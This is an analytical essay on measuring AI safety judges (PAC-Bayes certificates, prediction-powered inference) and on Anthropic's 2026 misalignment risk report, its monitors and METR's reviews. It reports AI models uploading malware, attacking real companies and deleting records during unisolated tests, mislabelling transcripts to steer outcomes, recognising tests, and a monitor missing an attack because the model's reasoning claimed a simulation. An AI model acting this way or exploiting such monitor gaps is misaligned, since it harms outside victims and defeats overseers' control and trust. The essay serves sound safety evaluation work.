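Reported miss rates also need to be read carefully. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6 per cent for its judge, but this is the 26 harmful responses the judge missed divided by all 270 responses. Based on the paper's other figures, about 195 responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13 per cent of them.

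The opposite problem appears in *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests replies to people seeking mental health support. Its judge caught more than 91 per cent of harmful replies and agreed with experts 78 to 87 per cent of the time. But kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, so chance alone would have produced agreement roughly two thirds to four fifths of the time. A judge that flags nearly everything in a mostly harmful sample will score well on detection and raw agreement.

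### A certificate for a judge

All these comparisons estimate a judge's accuracy from a sample. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) instead proves an upper limit on a judge's error rate, using a PAC-Bayes bound. The bound needs no held-out data, because the same labelled examples can train the judge and certify it.

The method starts from a guardrail model, a language model that a company has already trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It leaves the model unchanged and trains only an adaptor, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the model to a new set of safety rules. These numbers are then rounded coarsely and compressed into a string of bits. Each extra bit roughly halves the probability that the prior gives an adaptor, so an adaptor of $|h|$ bits has a divergence from the prior of about $|h|\ln 2$, plus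 a little for recording the length.

This works only if the adaptor is tiny. The paper's most compact design, LoRA-GT, stores one scaling factor for the whole network instead of one for each layer. For a guardrail model with 32 layers, this can reduce the adaptor's description from 576 bits to 80. If such a judge is wrong on 18 per cent of 792 examples, the certified upper limit on its true error rate is about 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With the same error on 300,567 examples, the limit is about 19 per cent.

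Lamb and colleagues tested five guardrail models, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, on four benchmarks. The table shows the range across the five models. For the ordinary adaptors, it includes only those with the lowest test error, which makes them look slightly better than they are.

| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Test error, ordinary adaptor | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
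|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9–11% | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8–12% | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11–12% | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14–15% | 16–21% | 17–23% |

The certificates for ordinary adaptors were all vacuous. Those for LoRA-GT were impressive for models with billions of parameters, and on the two larger benchmarks some were within a percentage point of the test error. But the certifiable judges made more mistakes than ordinary ones, and on Egida they made well over 50% more.

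A simple held-out test gave tighter certificates than the PAC-Bayes method once Lamb and colleagues set aside about 10 per cent of the examples on the two small benchmarks, or 1 per cent on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods were within 3 percentage points. The PAC-Bayes certificate is most useful to someone who has a few hundred labels and can't set aside 80 of them for testing.

More importantly for safety, the certificate bounds the judge's overall error, not the share of harmful outputs that it misses. If 2 per cent of outputs are harmful, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of 2 per cent, far below any certificate in the table. Applying the same theorem only to the harmful examples could bound the miss rate, but the certificate would be looser because there would be fewer examples.

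### Conditions of the certificate

The theorem requires four things:

- The model that the judge monitors stays the same, along with its system prompt, its sampling settings and the mix of prompts that users send.
- The certification examples and the future cases are i.i.d. draws from that one source.
- The labels are correct.
- The base model doesn't depend on the certification examples.

The first two conditions make the certificate narrow. The responses in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, so that certificate applies only to judging Alpaca-7B's outputs. For a different model, developers would need a new labelled sample. The sample may include attacks, but the certificate no longer applies if attackers later change their methods.

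The fourth condition allows the base model to know a lot about harmful text in general, as long as it hasn't learned from these examples. Suppose it had memorised the labels of all 792 Egida examples during pretraining. An adaptor of only 80 bits could then label them all correctly, because the base model already contained the answers. It could receive a certificate of about 8 per cent even if the judge was wrong half the time on new outputs.

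Lamb and colleagues write that they are "not aware" of the benchmarks being in the base models' training data, which is weaker than knowing they are absent. OpenAI Moderation and BeaverTails were public by 2023, before any of the five guardrail models were released. The usual check, measuring error on a separate test set, would also fail if the pretraining data had included that test set. Testing on newly written and newly labelled examples would reveal the problem.

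Labels from another model would break the third condition. The theorem would still hold, but it would bound only how often the judge disagrees with the labelling model. If that model misses a kind of harm and the judge learns to miss it too, the certificate improves. The judge's true error rate is at most the certified disagreement plus the labeller's own error rate. If the certified disagreement is 17 per cent and the labeller is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the judge is wrong at most 27 per cent of the time. Someone would still have to measure the labeller's error rate against a more reliable source.

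### Adding a few human labels

People can supply the missing number by labelling a small random sample of outputs. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines those labels with the judge's verdicts on everything else. Let $\hat p$ be the share that the judge flags among a large number of unlabelled outputs. For each of $m$ outputs that people label, let $\hat Y_j$ be 1 if the judge flags it and $Y_j$ be 1 if people call it harmful. The corrected estimate is

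$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j).$$

The sum measures how much the judge overcounts or undercounts harm in the labelled sample, and the formula subtracts that error from the judge's overall figure. The formula doesn't require a separate estimate of the catch rate.

Suppose the judge flags 2 per cent of 100,000 outputs, and people label another 1,000. The judge flags 20 of these, and people agree that 10 of the 20 are harmful. If people also find 10 harmful outputs among those the judge passed, its misses and false alarms cancel out, and the estimate stays at 2.0 per cent. If they find only one, the judge has overcounted by 9 in 1,000, and the estimate falls to 1.1 per cent. The two cases correspond roughly to the catch rates of 50 and 95 per cent in the original example. We couldn't distinguish those rates using the judge's verdicts alone.

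The 95 per cent intervals are about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent in the first case and 0.4 to 1.8 per cent in the second. The 1,000 human labels alone would have given almost the same intervals, because when harm is rare, the judge's false alarms add about as much noise as its correct flags remove.

A tuned version does better by giving the judge less weight. Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}Y_j+\lambda\Big(\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat Y_j\Big).$$

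Setting $\lambda=0$ leaves out the judge, and $\lambda=1$ gives the original formula. In both cases the best value is about one half. The 1,000 labels then give the precision of about 1,300 labels in the first case and 1,800 in the second. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it judges.

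*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes earlier evidence that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics with very few labels, and sets a minimum of 15 labels. In its simulations, the corrected tests kept their false-positive rates close to the intended level. But if 2 per cent of outputs are harmful, a sample of 15 has about a three in four chance of containing none, so a safety claim about rare harm needs far more labels.

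Correcting for the judge's errors requires reviewers to check a random sample of outputs. If they check only flagged outputs, they will never find the harm that the judge missed. The sample must also come from the same stream of outputs that the safety claim covers. After an update to the tested model, the judge may catch a different share of harm, even if its verdicts look the same as before.

The method treats the human labels as the truth, but people disagree about harm. The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.69. If reviewers miss a fifth of harmful outputs and never mark a harmless one as harmful, the corrected estimate will be a fifth too low on average, however many outputs they label.

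## Developers' risk reports based on their own monitoring and tests

People can correct a judge's count of harmful outputs by labelling a random sample, but this doesn't work for the worst harms because no sample contains any. A company that wants to know whether its AI might cause a catastrophe therefore has to use indirect evidence, most of which comes from its own monitoring and tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a detailed example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in August to cover its models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2. Part of the report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or acts in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

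According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the rating was "very low" in February, and Anthropic attributed the change since then to incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems. The change counts in favour of the method, because a self-assessment that could only come out well would be worthless.

### The argument, premise by premise

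The threat is that a model with broad access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic describes eight ways this could happen. They include sandbagging (deliberately doing poor work) on safety research, hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic then argues for eight claims:

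| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed | Anthropic's assessment of what its models can do |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour that Anthropic has observed, and no sign of covert misbehaviour |
| 3. Severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to exist unnoticed | Experience with earlier models, training experiments and Anthropic's alignment tests |
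| 4. Expected harm from severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Similar evidence, which is weaker here, and the models' limited abilities |
| 5. People would probably prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Monitoring, mainly of use inside Anthropic |
| 6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent it from the misalignment in claim 3 | Little, since Anthropic relies mainly on claim 3 |
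| 7. The eight pathways are enough to consider | Anthropic's judgement |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone builds in deliberately is low | Judgement about how hard it would be and who would want to |

Most of the argument depends on claim 1. Anthropic has found no covert sabotage and takes this as evidence that there is little or none, which follows only if its models couldn't have hidden it. Using the same finding to support claim 1 would repeat Roxanne's mistake with her gauge, because Anthropic would also have found nothing if a model had hidden its sabotage perfectly.

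Claim 1 therefore needs a direct test, such as telling a model to carry out a secret side task while a monitor watches. METR (2026), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, has built a prototype of such a test. If the monitor catches the model, this is good evidence that the model has limited ability to escape notice, provided it was really trying.

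Claim 3 is supported partly by extrapolation. Anthropic assumes that models trained in similar ways behave similarly, so it treats a good record for earlier models as evidence about the next one. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released. Mythos 5 followed in June, and in September Anthropic reported that it seemed to be an outlier for bad results on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning. The earlier models' results gave little warning of this change, like the early readings in the slope example.

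Anthropic has also deliberately trained models to be misaligned and found their misbehaviour easy to notice. This is useful evidence about the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows how to create. Misalignment that arises by accident could be harder to notice. Anthropic says it became less confident in this evidence after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

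### Why METR agreed

In October, METR published a review of this argument, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

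Jurkovic and colleagues thus reached Anthropic's conclusion largely from a different premise, that the model can't carry out a long, hidden plan. If it can't, it matters less whether it would try or whether a monitor would detect it. But this premise gets weaker as models become more capable, while the weaknesses in the rest of the argument remain.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement was based partly on information from Anthropic, and it concerns the ability to do research, not sabotage.

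In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The claim relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on this evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported such automation.

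### What a million quiet sessions can show

Suppose a developer monitors a million sessions and the monitor flags no sabotage. Let $p$ be the share of sessions that contain sabotage and $s$ the share of those that the monitor catches. If sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no flags in $n$ sessions is

$$(1-sp)^n\approx e^{-nsp}.$$

This falls to 5 per cent when $nsp$ is about 3. With 95 per cent confidence, the developer can therefore say that $p\le 3/(ns)$.

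| Share of sabotage the monitor catches | Upper limit per million sessions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0% | none |

As with a judge's verdicts, the developer can't work out the catch rate from the quiet sessions and has to estimate it separately, usually from planted examples. If a monitor catches all 50 planted cases, its catch rate for cases of that kind is at least 94 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But if only one in ten real cases resembles the planted ones and the monitor misses all the others, its true catch rate could be about 9 per cent, which raises the limit from about 3 per million to about 32 per million.

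It therefore matters who wrote the examples. Anthropic evaluated its offline monitors, which check transcripts after the event, and described the results in an appendix to its report. After seeing examples that the public version leaves out, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version cannot correct for this because they cannot see those examples.

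In September, Anthropic tried its new offline monitors on the three cybersecurity incidents it had studied in depth, which nobody had designed as tests of a monitor. The monitors caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that the model was in a simulation and nobody was being harmed. Three incidents are too few to rule out a catch rate as low as 14 per cent. Anthropic had also already found these incidents, so they may be easier to catch than ones that are still hidden.

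Two other kinds of monitor did better. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch such behaviour reliably. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents.

Anthropic's claim 5 assumes that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that many of its attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, and that catching one could be enough. If a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000. But an excuse that gets past a monitor once will probably get past it again. In one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate test runs, and Anthropic didn't notice any of the attacks until it searched its old transcripts in July.

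The number of monitored sessions can be wrong too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters deployed in May 2025 did not run on Anthropic's contractors' conversations until April 2026. Those filters block help with biological weapons and are unrelated to sabotage, but a monitor could have a similar gap, and a lack of alerts from the sessions it missed would not be evidence that they were safe. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the disclosures in Anthropic's own report.

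Finally, the calculation treats sessions as independent draws from one fixed source. A model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could go through a million ordinary sessions without failing, then fail in many sessions at once when those circumstances arise.

### Models that help with their own assessment

Developers also use models to search their own records. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

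The search found all four incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four one time in 16. But Anthropic already knew about these four when it set up the search, and an incident with none of the expected signs would never have reached Claude.

A model can undermine such a review through ordinary mistakes. When researchers from Redwood Research and METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, they used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, so even a careful reader of the first batch would have missed them.

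A model could also distort a review on purpose. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed leading models in simulated high-stakes situations, where the models sometimes mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen later. The researchers constructed these situations, so the results don't show how often models would do this in practice, but a developer can't assume a model will label honestly when the labels affect how the developer trains or judges a model.

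In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic treated the possibility that the model could undermine its own assessment as a separate risk, and argued that the model could not do so. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" and hoped to improve its assessments as models became better at subversion. The August report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Such a review can find mistakes in the reasoning, but Claude's approval adds little assurance, because a misaligned model would also have reason to approve.

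Asking a model why it did something has similar limits. When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents on 30 July, it wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and regretted making claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Mythos 5 had also been more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

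One check using the same model worked better. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the systems were real. They had the same training but no unfinished task to justify, so the check could expose an error in the original's reasoning, but not one that training had given to every copy.

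### When a model recognises a test

Developers infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. This inference is weak if the model can tell the two apart. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in 5 of every 10,000 tests, and the tests will understate the rate in use by a factor of 20.

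In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, since tests may be weaker when a model can recognise them. In August, Anthropic argued that it had stress-tested its assessment against this problem, but it listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. A developer can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but models don't always write down everything that affects their behaviour.

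In the cybersecurity incidents, Claude models did real harm while stating that they were in a test. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

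Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. This could mean that they can tell a simulation from the real world, or that they call situations simulated when it is convenient. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

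### Tests that were not isolated

The incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. All the exercises came from the same outside partner. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this too. Because the tests were supposed to be isolated, Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards against hacking that its released models have. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

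Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public collection from which most programmers install Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it realised they were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding no way to abandon its task.

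The false assumption therefore came to light only after harm had occurred. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then the April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

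The first search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, also missed some tests that had internet access. Anthropic found those tests in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR, so METR's involvement was useful before METR had read anything. The tests contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

When an argument with several premises fails, the failure doesn't show which premise was wrong. Anthropic at first told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the company later retreated from this position. Anthropic now holds both that the tests should have been isolated and that the models were misaligned.

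Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own exercise. The model again took unauthorised actions, and because the access was deliberate, a misconfiguration cannot explain them. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts from that test when it published its risk report.

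Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs of simulation and signs of reality. It has since added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

### Several lines of evidence, staged release and outside review

Developers can reply that they don't rely on any single test. Anthropic combines experience with earlier models, training experiments, alignment tests and monitoring, and adds layers of defence in case one fails. This is sensible, since one method may catch a fault that another misses. But several of these methods depend on claim 1, that models can't hide what they are doing. If that claim is false, those methods could all fail together.

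Anthropic can use a model internally for a while before deciding whether to release it, and errors in that period affect fewer people. This staged release protects the public better than it tests for the risk in this part of the report, which is that a model tampers with important work inside an organisation such as an AI company. A model could sabotage safety research during internal use, so that period isn't a safe trial for this risk. Anthropic's staff already used Model 2 heavily to write software and produce training data.

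Outside reviews vary in how much new evidence they add. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review provides an independent judgement of the argument, but it can't reveal an incident that Anthropic failed to record.

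METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. It relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member, but also ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

METR's tests of Mythos 5 in June come closer to an independent check, because METR chose the tasks and ran them itself. The UK institute's exercise also comes closer, and it produced a result Anthropic's tests had not predicted. METR's investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents should also produce new evidence, because Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information.

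In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, several of which have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

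The latest disagreement came in November. Anthropic had said in its August report that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research enough to reach its threshold for concern. METR, with much greater access to private information, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low but that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

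METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, explaining that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that the redactions existed, and describe some of what they covered. Outsiders therefore have a second opinion on Anthropic's evidence from people who have seen much more of it, but they can't check that opinion for themselves.
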